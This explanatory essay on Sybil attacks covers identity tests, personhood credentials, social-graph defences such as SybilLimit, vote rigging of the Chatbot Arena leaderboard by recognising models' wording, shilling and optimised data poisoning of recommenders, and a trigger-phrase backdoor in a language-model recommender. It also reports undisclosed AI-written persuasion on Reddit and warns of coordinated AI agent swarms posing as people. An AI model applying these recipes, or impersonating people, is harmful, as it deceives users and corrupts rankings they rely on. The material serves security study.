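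A computer in this position has only three ways to learn that two identities belong to different owners. It can rely on a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or let other identities vouch for them. Douceur argues that the last two fail in any large network.

### Testing for a scarce resource

A direct test has to demand something that one machine could not do twice, and Douceur describes three such tests. The tester can ask for identities and accept only replies that arrive within a short window, which uses up bandwidth. It can send each identity a large block of random data to store, then ask for excerpts. Or it can ask each identity to find text that, when combined with a random number and run through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result ending in a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

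Suppose each identity must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary phone ten seconds, and an attacker has a server 1,000 times as fast. If the tester sends out all the puzzles at once and allows ten seconds, the server can answer for 1,000 identities. Making the puzzles harder doesn't reduce that number, because if a puzzle takes a phone 100 seconds, the tester has to allow 100 seconds, and the server can still solve 1,000. The number of identities depends only on the ratio between the attacker's resources and those of the weakest honest participant.

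If the puzzles don't all arrive at once, the attacker doesn't need a fast machine. A phone can solve one, register an identity, and start on the next, which gives it 8,640 identities after a day. Open websites can't set all the puzzles at once because their users sign up at different times. Repeating the test slows the attacker but still allows many identities. With a one-minute puzzle per identity per week, one machine can maintain 10,080 identities, and Yu, Shi and colleagues accept that a million hijacked machines could then cast 10 billion votes on an item.

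Storage is a partial exception. The tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, so the attacker has to hold a separate block for every identity. But a test that fills most of an attacker's disk also fills most of an honest user's disk.

A fee also avoids the timing problem, because the attacker can't spend the same dollar on a second identity. It still favours whoever has more money, and *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) warns that asking for payment may scare away many potential users.

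Another response is to stop counting identities. In Bitcoin, a participant's chance of adding the next block of transactions depends on its share of the network's computing power, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing one machine among a thousand identities. That works for a ledger, but on a film site or in an election it would allocate votes by computing power instead of one per person.

### Why vouching doesn't help

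A newcomer could instead collect endorsements from identities the system has already accepted. If the system requires $q$ endorsements, an attacker who obtains $q$ identities by any means can use them to endorse an unlimited number of others. With $q=10$, ten colluding machines are enough. Three machines are also enough if their combined resources equal those of 13 of the weakest machines, because they can then pass enough direct tests to obtain the remaining identities they need.

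Even one weak machine can pose as many participants if honest computers test identities at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest computers and an identity is accepted once ten of them endorse it. The attacker can pass the tests of each group of ten under a different name and end up with 100 accepted identities. A system that can tolerate one-third of its identities being bad can then tolerate only one bad machine in 300. To prevent this, every computer in the network would have to test every identity at the same moment.

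Douceur also noted that many systems already rely implicitly on a central authority. One storage network of the time derived identities from internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates them. A privacy-motivated change in how computers set their addresses would have removed this protection against false identities, even if the storage network itself had not changed.

### Radios and rooms

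A physical limit can be harder to get around than a computational one. A simple radio can transmit on only one channel at a time, so a sensor can assign each neighbour a different channel, tell them all to transmit, and listen to one channel at random. If one device is posing as five of the sensor's 20 neighbours, four of the 20 channels are silent. Each round then has a 20% chance of exposing a fake, and ten rounds have an 89% chance of exposing at least one. The test makes all the neighbours respond simultaneously, as Douceur's argument requires, but an attacker with five radios passes it.

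One proposal groups identities by their apparent position on the internet, which a computer can estimate from message delays. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a moderate number of real positions, perhaps a few tens, can fabricate the rest.

People can also be in only one place at a time. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants an identity gathers at the same hour and leaves with one anonymous token. If several towns hold parties at once, nobody can attend two. This satisfies the simultaneity condition without identity documents or biometrics, but everyone has to turn up, and the organisers have to be honest about how many tokens they hand out.

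### Certified identity and the price of a phone number

A government or company can make second identities hard to get by checking passports or driving licences. But Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues doubt that users worldwide would trust any single authority, and note that it would also give attackers a single target. Many people also don't want to hand over such documents to rate a film.

Most sites therefore use weaker substitutes. An attacker can get around a limit per internet address by stealing unused addresses or renting a *botnet*, a collection of hijacked computers with their own real addresses. CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Even before capable AI, an attacker could get past them by reposting them on another website for its visitors to solve.

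Platforms commonly check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number, and the strength of this check depends on what a number costs. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks sellers who rent out numbers to receive a single verification code. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At the US price, 1,000 verifications cost $260. A platform can still close fake accounts after it sees how they behave, so a long campaign costs more than the initial sign-ups.

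### Personhood credentials

*Proof of personhood* checks that each participant is a distinct human being, regardless of who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a version in which an issuer gives someone a credential after checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder can later prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one.

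To stop one person from opening nine accounts on the same site, the holder's device combines a secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. The pseudonym is always the same for that person on that site, so the site can recognise a second account. The person has a different pseudonym on every other site. Two sites can't match these pseudonyms, and if the cryptography is designed well, they can't do so even with the issuer's help. On the film site with nine honest raters, this reduces the attacker's nine votes to one, so the median again reflects the honest ratings.

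The case for these credentials has grown stronger as AI has improved. Programs can now write like people and solve puzzles designed to stop them, so checks based on behaviour are getting worse at telling people from machines. A credential doesn't depend on behaviour, and it still lets a person have a program act for them within the limits of one identity. It can also be more private than the likely alternative of every site requiring a passport.

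Privacy is nonetheless the most common objection, and it concerns issuing credentials more than using them. An issuer that promises one credential per person has to recognise people who come back for a second, which usually means keeping a record of their documents or bodies. The company World uses a device that photographs people's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting such data in Spain. Cryptography can hide which credential someone uses, but it can't make the issuer delete a scan it secretly kept.

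Any strict check also excludes honest people. Some have no documents, some have irises or fingerprints that scanners can't read, and some have good reason to fear the issuer. If websites come to require a credential for ordinary activities, an issuer can shut a person out of much of public life by refusing or revoking it. Having several issuers reduces that power, but a person could then collect a credential from each, so five independent issuers would allow up to five identities per person.

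A credential also can't prove who is using it. People can sell or rent theirs, and are more likely to if they are poor and have little other use for it. In 2023, news reports described a black market where accounts verified by World sold for around $30. At that price, 1,000 identities cost $30,000 instead of $260. Issuers can make renting riskier, for example by requiring a fresh face scan at each use, but this brings back some of the privacy problem. Personhood credentials raise the price of a fake vote, perhaps a hundredfold, and help most where a vote is worth less to the attacker than that higher price.

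### Friendship as evidence

In 2006, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues suggested using the trust of honest people, which attackers can't generate with software. Their system, SybilGuard, uses a network in which a link between two identities means their owners know and trust each other. An attacker can create a million identities and link them to each other at will, but has to deceive a real person to create an *attack edge*, a link between a fake identity and an honest one. If there are few attack edges, the fakes form a large region with disproportionately few links to the rest of the network.

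Participants can exploit this without seeing the whole network. Each participant, called a node, draws up a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so a message that arrives from friend A might always leave towards friend D. Each participant follows these tables from node to node to trace a *random route* through the network. Routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. Anyone can also trace a route backwards, because each outgoing link matches exactly one incoming link.

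An honest node (the verifier) decides whether to accept another node (the suspect) as follows:

1. Both trace a route of fixed length, about 2,000 steps in a network of a million people.
2. The nodes along the suspect's route record the suspect's public key.
3. The verifier accepts the suspect if their routes cross and the node at the crossing confirms the record.

Two honest routes usually cross for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. If each route were a random sample of 2,000 people from a million, the two would share four people on average, and the chance of no overlap would be about 2%. Consecutive steps aren't independent, so the true overlap is smaller, but the same reasoning applies.

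If the verifier's route stays among honest nodes, a fake node's route can reach it only by crossing an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge, however many fake nodes started them. They differ only in how many steps they have taken when they arrive, and the honest nodes accept one key for each possible number of steps. With routes of 2,000 steps, each attack edge therefore gives the attacker at most about 2,000 accepted identities, even with a billion fake nodes behind it.

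This limit is loose. An attacker with 500 attack edges can create enough fake identities to match a million honest users. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard gives no limit, because a long route is too likely to enter the fake region.

### Shorter routes and a tighter limit

In *SybilLimit* (2008), Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the single long route with many short ones. Each node traces a number of routes proportional to the square root of the number of links in the network, but each route has only about ten steps. The suspect registers its key at the last link of each of its routes, and the verifier checks whether any of its own routes ends at one of those links.

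In each round of routes, an attacker can claim at most as many last links through one attack edge as there are steps in a route, which is now about ten instead of 2,000. Some of the verifier's routes will still stray into the fake region, where the attacker can claim anything. The verifier therefore counts the suspects it has accepted through each of its own last links and refuses more through any link whose count is well above the average. This limits how many fakes a stray route can let in.

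In simulations with a million honest nodes, SybilLimit accepted about ten fakes per attack edge, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to match the number of honest nodes. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also proved that any method of this kind must accept at least about one fake per attack edge, so none can do much better. SybilLimit's guarantee excludes a small fraction of honest verifiers, usually those close to an attack edge.

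### Are honest people well enough connected?

Both systems assume that social networks are *fast mixing*, which means that the position of a random walk soon becomes almost independent of where it started. The number of steps this takes must grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. Otherwise, short routes stay near their starting points, and honest routes from different parts of the network don't meet.

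Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested this on the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, and on a network of computer scientists who had written papers together. They reported that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim disputed this in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), noting that the earlier tests had removed people with few links, which makes a network mix faster, and had counted the fakes that got in but not the honest people who were kept out.

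Mohaisen and colleagues measured mixing directly, as the number of steps a random walker takes before the chance of finding it in any given group of people is within 0.1 of its long-run value. This standard is looser than the one used in the theory behind SybilLimit. LiveJournal still needed about 1,500 to 2,500 steps from the worst starting points, and Facebook, YouTube and the computer scientists' network needed about 100 to 400. Most starting points needed fewer steps, but still more than the 10 or 15 used to test SybilLimit.

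Longer routes would let honest people meet again, but they would weaken the defence. The probability that a route of $w$ steps from a random honest node crosses one of $g$ attack edges is at most $gw/n$. With a million honest nodes and 1,000 attack edges, this bound is 1% for ten steps, but 200% for 2,000 steps, which guarantees nothing. Longer routes also let in more fakes per attack edge. If the operator keeps routes short, honest people in small, close-knit communities are the most likely to be rejected. Viswanath and colleagues, cited by Mohaisen and colleagues, found that several defences of this type in effect rank people by how well connected they are to the verifier, and so perform poorly when a network has strong communities.

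*Keep your friends close* reports that networks of people who really know each other, such as co-authors, mix more slowly than networks in which a link means little, such as Facebook. Choosing a network with stronger ties therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it makes attack edges harder to obtain but also makes honest people harder to connect by short routes.

Real attackers also didn't behave as the designers expected. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had befriended real users and had no links to other fakes. Among the minority that did link to each other, no group was tightly knit enough for existing community-based methods to detect. Limiting attackers to ten fakes per attack edge doesn't stop them when every fake has several attack edges. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) simulated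 such attacks on a real network and found that defences of this type performed poorly.

The evidence from Renren undermines the hope that a friend list on a large website records strong trust. The mathematics of SybilLimit still holds, because Yu and colleagues said from the start that a link must mean strong trust, unlike a contact in a chat room. A network of colleagues who vouch for each other in person might still support such a defence, if it mixed well enough.

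### Fake people that can hold a conversation

Befriending strangers used to take human effort, since someone had to write the messages and keep each character consistent. Language models remove much of that work. In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had used accounts there to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments over four months without members' knowledge. Some of the comments were written in invented roles, such as a trauma counsellor.

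The experiment shows that a small team can keep up many plausible characters among attentive readers, but not that such accounts can run unattended, because the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect coordinated groups of AI agents, each with its own memory and style, to go further. Their paper is a warning and doesn't measure how common these groups are. But if they are right, social ties become easier to fake, and so does the varied behaviour that platforms use to distinguish one person with 1,000 accounts from 1,000 people. Requirements that AI doesn't make easier to meet, such as phone numbers and credentials, then matter more.

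### Rigging a leaderboard of language models

Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by popular vote, shows how these costs add up. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and updates the ranking. Developers value a high ranking, so they have a motive to cheat.

An attacker can often recognise a model by its wording, even though voting-based leaderboards hide which model wrote each answer to stop visitors favouring one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the words that each model used in reply to chosen prompts. For most of the 22 models, the classifier could tell a target model from the others with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker sends one of those prompts, votes if the target appears,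 and otherwise abstains.

The researchers simulated this attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. They assumed 95% accuracy and obtained these figures:

| Move in the ranking | Votes cast | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place in the ranking usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. The attacker needs far more interactions than votes because the site picks the models at random, and with about 130 models, the target appears in only about one comparison in 65. Monitoring only votes would therefore miss most of the attacker's activity.

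Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other comparisons. The site fits a score $r$ to every model so that the probability of model $a$ beating model $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} .$$

The ranking method fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly shifts the position of the target, the model the attacker wants to promote. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use every comparison to help the target, for instance by voting against a rival ranked just above it. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 votes, this raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target. Targets still rose five or six places when they never appeared in a comparison.

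Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. Their main experiments used 20,000 votes, about 2,000 per place gained, so "hundreds" looks like a favourable case. They count every comparison as a vote, so their 20,000 is comparable to the interactions in the table, not the votes.

Both teams used simulations and warned the site in 2024, before publishing. The operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking, and they already had some protection against bots. The simulations show how many votes an attacker would have to get past those protections, but not how hard that would be.

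*Exploring and Mitigating* also gives a formula for the cost of an attack with $N$ interactions:

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of interactions that the site allows per account. With no protection, one account is enough and the whole attack costs about $440, the price of building the classifier. Suppose the site requires a verified phone number and allows 100 interactions per account. Moving from second to first then takes 450 accounts, which add only $117 at the US price of $0.26. If each account required a $30 credential, they would add $13,500.

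Making each action expensive could limit an attacker more. If the site counted only prompts that nobody had used before, an attacker who trained a new classifier for each one would spend an estimated $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. But Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker might avoid most of this cost. A developer promoting its own model could avoid all of it by hiding a watermark in the model's answers.

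The site can also look for accounts that vote strangely. A statistical test catches attackers who vote at random when their target doesn't appear, but not those who copy the public ranking instead. To catch these, the site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for accounts that follow the alterations, though larger alterations make the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker using their method could cut the ordinary test's detection rate to 20% by casting about 20% normal votes, while giving up less than 15% of the gain in rank.

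None of these checks would stop someone who pays real people to vote, because each voter has one genuine identity. This is not a Sybil attack, and the only remaining limits are the price of a vote and the chance that someone reveals the scheme.

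## How do fake profiles change what a collaborative filter recommends?

A collaborative filter bases each user's recommendations on a small part of the data, so an attacker can change what a user sees with only a few fake accounts if the system treats those accounts as good evidence of that user's taste. To change a leaderboard, which gives everyone the same ranking, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest voters.

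### User-based neighbours

A recommender's data form a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because nobody can rate more than a small share of the items. The recommender predicts the missing ratings and suggests the items with the highest predictions.

The *user-based* method predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of similar users. It compares the user's past ratings with those of everyone who has rated the film, keeps the $k$ most similar people (the *neighbours*) and averages their ratings, weighted by similarity. If neighbour $v$ has similarity $w_v$ and rating $r_v$, the prediction is

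$$p=\frac{\sum_v w_v r_v}{\sum_v w_v} .$$

Suppose three honest neighbours with similarities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 rate a film 2, 3 and 2. The prediction is $4.9/2.1$, or 2.33, and the system doesn't recommend the film. An attacker now adds three fake users who each have similarity 0.9 and rate the film 5. If the system uses six neighbours, the prediction rises to $18.4/4.8$, or 3.83. If it uses three, the fake users fill all three places and the prediction is 5.

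Only users in the neighbourhood affect this prediction, even if the site has a million honest users. Films with few ratings are especially vulnerable, because only people who have rated a film can be neighbours for it. If a system uses 20 neighbours and only seven honest users have rated a film, 25 sufficiently similar fake profiles will fill at least 13 of the 20 places.

### Item-based neighbours

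The *item-based* method compares columns instead of rows. Two films are similar if the same people tend to like or dislike both. To predict a user's rating of a film, the system averages the user's ratings of similar films, weighting each by its similarity to the film in question.

Fake users can't add ratings to this average, because it includes only ratings by the person receiving the recommendation, but they can change the weights. Suppose a user gave *Alien* a 5 and a romantic comedy a 2, and the target film's similarities to them are 0.2 and 0.8. The prediction is 2.6. If fake profiles raise the similarity to *Alien* to 0.9 and lower the similarity to the comedy to 0.3, the prediction becomes 4.25. The prediction can never exceed the highest rating the user has given to a similar film.

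### Matrix factorisation

*Matrix factorisation* describes each user $u$ by a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ by another list $q_i$. Training chooses the numbers so that the dot product $p_u\cdot q_i$ is close to the known ratings. Nobody sets the meaning of the numbers in advance, but the first number in $p_u$ might end up measuring how much the user likes horror, and the first number in $q_i$ how much horror the film contains.

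With only one number per user and per film, and ratings measured from a neutral 3, the best value for a film when the users' numbers are fixed is

$$q=\frac{\sum_u p_u r_u}{\lambda+\sum_u p_u^2} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and four horror fans, each with $p=1$, gave a film 2 stars, or $-1$. Then $q=-0.8$, and the system predicts that another such fan would give it 2.2 stars.

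Now one fake user gives the film 5 stars, or $+2$. The prediction rises to 2.43 if the fake's other ratings look like those of a mild horror fan ($p=0.5$), to 2.67 for an ordinary fan ($p=1$) and to 3.0 for an extreme one ($p=2$). The fake gives the film the same rating in all three cases, but its other ratings determine how much that rating counts.

### What a fake profile contains

Researchers divide a fake profile into three parts. The *target item* is the one that the attacker wants to promote (a *push* attack) or demote (a *nuke* attack), and it gets the highest or lowest possible rating. *Selected items* link the profile to a particular audience or to well-known products. *Filler items*, usually chosen at random, make the profile long enough to resemble those of real users. The standard push attacks differ mainly in how they rate these other items:

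| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average for the whole site | The site's average rating |
| Average | None | Ratings at or near each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, rated 5 | Random ratings around the site's average | Which items are popular |
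| Segment | Items that the intended audience likes, rated 5 | All rated 1 | What that audience likes |

The average attack works because a profile whose ratings are close to each item's average is fairly similar to many users. Many sites display these averages. The bandwagon attack uses a bestseller list instead, because a fake profile that has rated a blockbuster has at least one item in common with a large share of real users.

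The segment attack is designed for item-based filtering. Each fake profile gives a rating of 5 to the target film and five famous horror films, and a rating of 1 to everything else. This makes the target look like a film that horror fans like and others don't. The filter is then less likely to recommend it to people who dislike horror, whose complaints might expose the attack.

### Prediction shift and hit ratio

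*Prediction shift* is the prediction after an attack minus the prediction before it, usually averaged over many users and target items. In the example with six neighbours it is $3.83-2.33=1.5$ stars. *Hit ratio* is the share of users whose top $N$ recommendations include the target.

A large prediction shift doesn't guarantee a high hit ratio. A film whose predicted rating rises from 2.33 to 3.83 stays off a user's top-ten list if ten other films have predictions above 4. Shops mostly show customers lists, so the hit ratio is usually closer to what a seller would pay for.

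### The first experiments

O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues showed in early work, including *Collaborative Recommendation* (2004), that fake users could both raise and lower the predictions of a user-based recommender. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl extended these tests to the item-based method and to recommendation lists. They used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film recommender. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users and tried to promote 22 films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each.

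The results for push attacks were as follows. The last column gives the expected number of target films in a user's top 40, calculated from the percentage increases that Lam and Riedl reported:

| Method and attack | Prediction shift, 25 fakes | Prediction shift, 100 fakes | Target films in the top 40, before and after 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, random | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
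| User-based, average | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based, random | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.8 |
| Item-based, average | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.5 |

Twenty-five fake profiles, 0.3% of the users, raised user-based predictions by one star. Increasing the number to 100 added only about a quarter of a star more, probably because the system used 20 neighbours and 25 fakes were already enough to fill a neighbourhood.

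The item-based method resisted the attacks much better. The choice of measure mattered here, because the random attack barely changed the average prediction but put more target films on users' lists than the average attack did. A random attack with 100 fake profiles, meant to demote the films, made the item-based system recommend them about four times as often. Lam and Riedl couldn't fully explain this, though they had seen small cases in which pushing an item for some users demoted it for others.

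Each fake profile rated every film in the system except the target, while the average real user had rated about 134. Lam and Riedl gave the profiles so many ratings because their system, like many practical ones, lowered the similarity score between users who had rated few of the same films. This made the profiles conspicuous, but the system's average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 stars, so an operator watching only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

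A manipulated prediction may also affect later honest ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which users shown a false prediction for a film tended to rate it closer to that prediction. Some people who receive a pushed recommendation may therefore give ratings that reinforce it.

### How much knowledge the attacker needs

Later simulations mostly used a smaller MovieLens data set, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A 1% attack on it adds about ten profiles. With the user-based method, the average attack could raise a film with an average rating to the top of the five-point scale. The bandwagon attack shifted predictions almost as much with only one popular film and about 50 fillers per profile, and it had a higher hit ratio. Hiding the items' average ratings would therefore do little to protect such a system.

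O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew little about the data. The attacker can learn more from the system with a *probe* attack, which involves opening an account, rating a few items and recording what the system recommends. The recommendations are based on the ratings of real users with similar tastes, so the attacker can copy the items and predicted ratings into fake profiles that resemble those of the real users.

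The item-based method's early success also depended partly on which attacks researchers had tried. Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for this method and tested the attack on people who had rated at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* 4 or 5. An average attack needed 10% fake profiles to put its target on 30% of top-ten lists. The segment attack achieved about the same share with 1%, although it aimed at horror fans rather than everyone. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) concluded that both methods were highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that systems combining several methods might be more robust.

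Demoting an item takes different tactics from promoting one. In a *love/hate* attack, each fake profile gives the target film a rating of 1 and about 50 random films a rating of 5, which requires no prior knowledge. It was the strongest of the standard nuke (demotion) attacks against the user-based method, with almost twice the effect of the average attack. Reversing the ratings to promote a film was less effective than even the random attack. Low ratings are uncommon in the MovieLens data, so a few can have a large effect. Most films are also already outside most users' top-ten lists, so keeping them out takes little effort.

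### Exploiting the prediction formula

An attacker who knows the algorithm can do much better than by imitating an average user. Some people rate generously and others harshly, so many user-based systems measure each rating from the rater's own average. Lam and Riedl used this formula:

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|} ,$$

where $\bar r_u$ is user $u$'s average rating and $\bar r_v$ is neighbour $v$'s. A 5 from someone who usually gives 2 counts for more than a 5 from someone who usually gives 4.

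The *popular attack* takes advantage of this. Each fake profile rates the target 5 but other popular films only 1 or 2, giving 2 to the better-liked ones. Similarity usually depends on whether two people's ratings rise and fall together, so a fake profile that gives 2 where others give 5, and 1 where they give 3, still looks similar to them.

With 99 such films, half rated 1 and half rated 2, the fake's average is about 1.5 and it rates the target about 3.5 higher. If a user with an average of 3 has only these fakes as neighbours, the prediction is about 6.5, which is above the top of the scale. Fakes with an ordinary average of 3.6 would add only 1.4 and give a prediction of 4.4, and many genuine favourites could still rank above the target.

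In simulations with 2% fake profiles of 100 items each, the popular attack put its target on 65% of top-ten lists, the probe attack on 34% and an average attack on 3%. The correction for harsh raters improves predictions for honest users, but it also lets an attacker make one rating count more.

### Computing the best profiles

The standard attacks build fake profiles using rules based on a person's understanding of how a recommender works. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) instead uses an optimisation algorithm to design the profiles. The attacker sets a numerical goal, such as a high predicted rating for one film or large errors across the whole site, then searches for the fake ratings that best achieve it after the system has trained on them.

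This is a problem inside another problem, because each change to the fake ratings changes the trained model. Retraining the model for every possible change would take far too long. Li and colleagues instead use the fact that, once training has finished, small changes to the model's numbers no longer reduce its training error. This condition makes it possible to calculate how the trained model would respond to a small change in a fake rating. If the users' numbers stay fixed, the effect of a fake rating $\tilde r$ on an item's numbers is

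$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial \tilde r}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_u p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\tilde p ,$$

where $\tilde p$ describes the fake user's apparent taste, $I$ is the identity matrix and the sum includes everyone who rated the item. In the example with four horror fans, raising the fake's rating by one star raises $q$ by 0.22 if the fake looks like an extreme fan, but by less than 0.1 if it looks like a mild one.

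The attack then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Train the model on the honest and fake ratings.
2. Calculate how changing each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal.
3. Adjust the fake ratings in the most useful direction.
4. Bring them back within the allowed scale and number of items per profile.

Optimisation lets the attacker pursue goals that have no obvious method, such as raising one film's predicted ratings while leaving other films' almost unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, the optimised profiles did more damage than random ones. But the most effective ratings can look unnatural, so Li and colleagues also developed a version that favours profiles resembling those of normal users, which makes the attack harder to detect but somewhat less effective.

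These attacks assume that the attacker knows all the honest ratings and the training method. This is reasonable for finding the worst case, but few real sellers have a copy of a shop's database. An attacker can instead collect public ratings, train a substitute model and optimise the fake profiles against it. How well the profiles work depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real system.

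Many newer recommenders replace the product $p_u\cdot q_i$ with a neural network. This makes the effect of each fake rating harder to calculate, but the recommender still learns from the same kind of user data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach by training a substitute network and using it to build fake users one at a time, giving each one the filler items most likely to help the target.

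### Federated recommenders

In a federated recommender, users' ratings stay on their phones. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each phone also keeps private the numbers that represent its owner, and shares its updates to the rest of the model, which usually includes the numbers that represent the items.

This gives a fake participant more freedom. A fake phone, like any Byzantine worker, can send any change to a film's numbers, while the most a fake user on an ordinary site can do directly is give the film 5 stars.

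The attacker still needs to know which direction to push. Users' tastes are private, so it isn't obvious which numbers would make a film appeal to them. Researchers have found several ways round this:

- *PipAttack* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) makes the target's numbers resemble those of popular items, which the system already recommends to many people.
- *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimates users' tastes from public activity, such as likes and comments. It remained highly effective when 3% of users were malicious and only 1% of interactions were public.
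- *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only the items' numbers, which the server sends to every participant anyway.

Robust aggregation has trouble with data that matter to only a few workers. Suppose 1,000 phones take part, 30 are fake and two honest users have rated an obscure film. If the server takes a median over only the phones that send a change for this film, the fakes make up 30 of the 32 and control the median. If it counts the other 968 phones as sending zero, the median is zero, which stops the attack but loses the two honest ratings, just as a median loses a rare word on a shared keyboard.

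The server often can't tell which phones have a real rating for the film. Mi and colleagues describe a common privacy measure in which phones also send changes for some items their owners never used. This hides the owners' real interests, but it also makes a change to an obscure film look normal when it comes from a phone whose owner has no interest in it.

### Recommenders built on language models

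A language model can recommend items from a text description of what a user has liked and a list of candidates. Its input then includes the items' titles and descriptions, which sellers usually write themselves.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, found that small changes to an item's text could greatly increase how often a recommender based on a large language model recommended it. This is an exploratory attack because the attacker changes the text after training. It requires no fake users, so a site that verified every account would still be vulnerable.

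Fake users can plant a backdoor in a recommender. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025), Ning, Fan and Li added a trigger phrase to some items' titles and had fake users interact with those items. A model trained on this activity learned to favour titles that contained the trigger. The attacker could then promote another item by adding the phrase to its title. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to work.

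This 1% counts training examples, while a 1% attack on MovieLens counts profiles, so the two are not directly comparable. The backdoor lasts only as long as the trained model. The attacker also has to be able to edit titles, which a marketplace seller usually can do but a film studio usually can't on a site with its own catalogue.

### Manipulation of real platforms

All these results come from researchers attacking their own copies of a recommender. Evidence from real platforms shows that people do manipulate ratings and activity, but it rarely shows how this affected personalized recommendations.

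Lam and Riedl note that by 2004 Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that eBay users bought good feedback from each other to improve their reputations. In 2001, Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who didn't exist, which deceived readers directly rather than through a recommender.

The cosmetics company Sunday Riley is a clearer case of multiple identities. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company's managers, including the founder, had told employees to review its products on Sephora's website under false identities. Employees received an email with instructions to create three accounts each and an explanation of how to hide their internet addresses. The company settled the case.

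Fake listening can be more lucrative. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using automated accounts to stream his songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs, would produce 661,440 streams a day. He allegedly spread the streams over thousands of songs so that none would attract attention. Although the aim was royalties, music services also use listening records to decide what to recommend.

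The best evidence of an effect on sales comes from paid reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in the number of reviews and the average rating. They used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to test for causation, and concluded that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor. But the reviewers were often real customers with real accounts, so this was mostly bribery rather than a Sybil attack.

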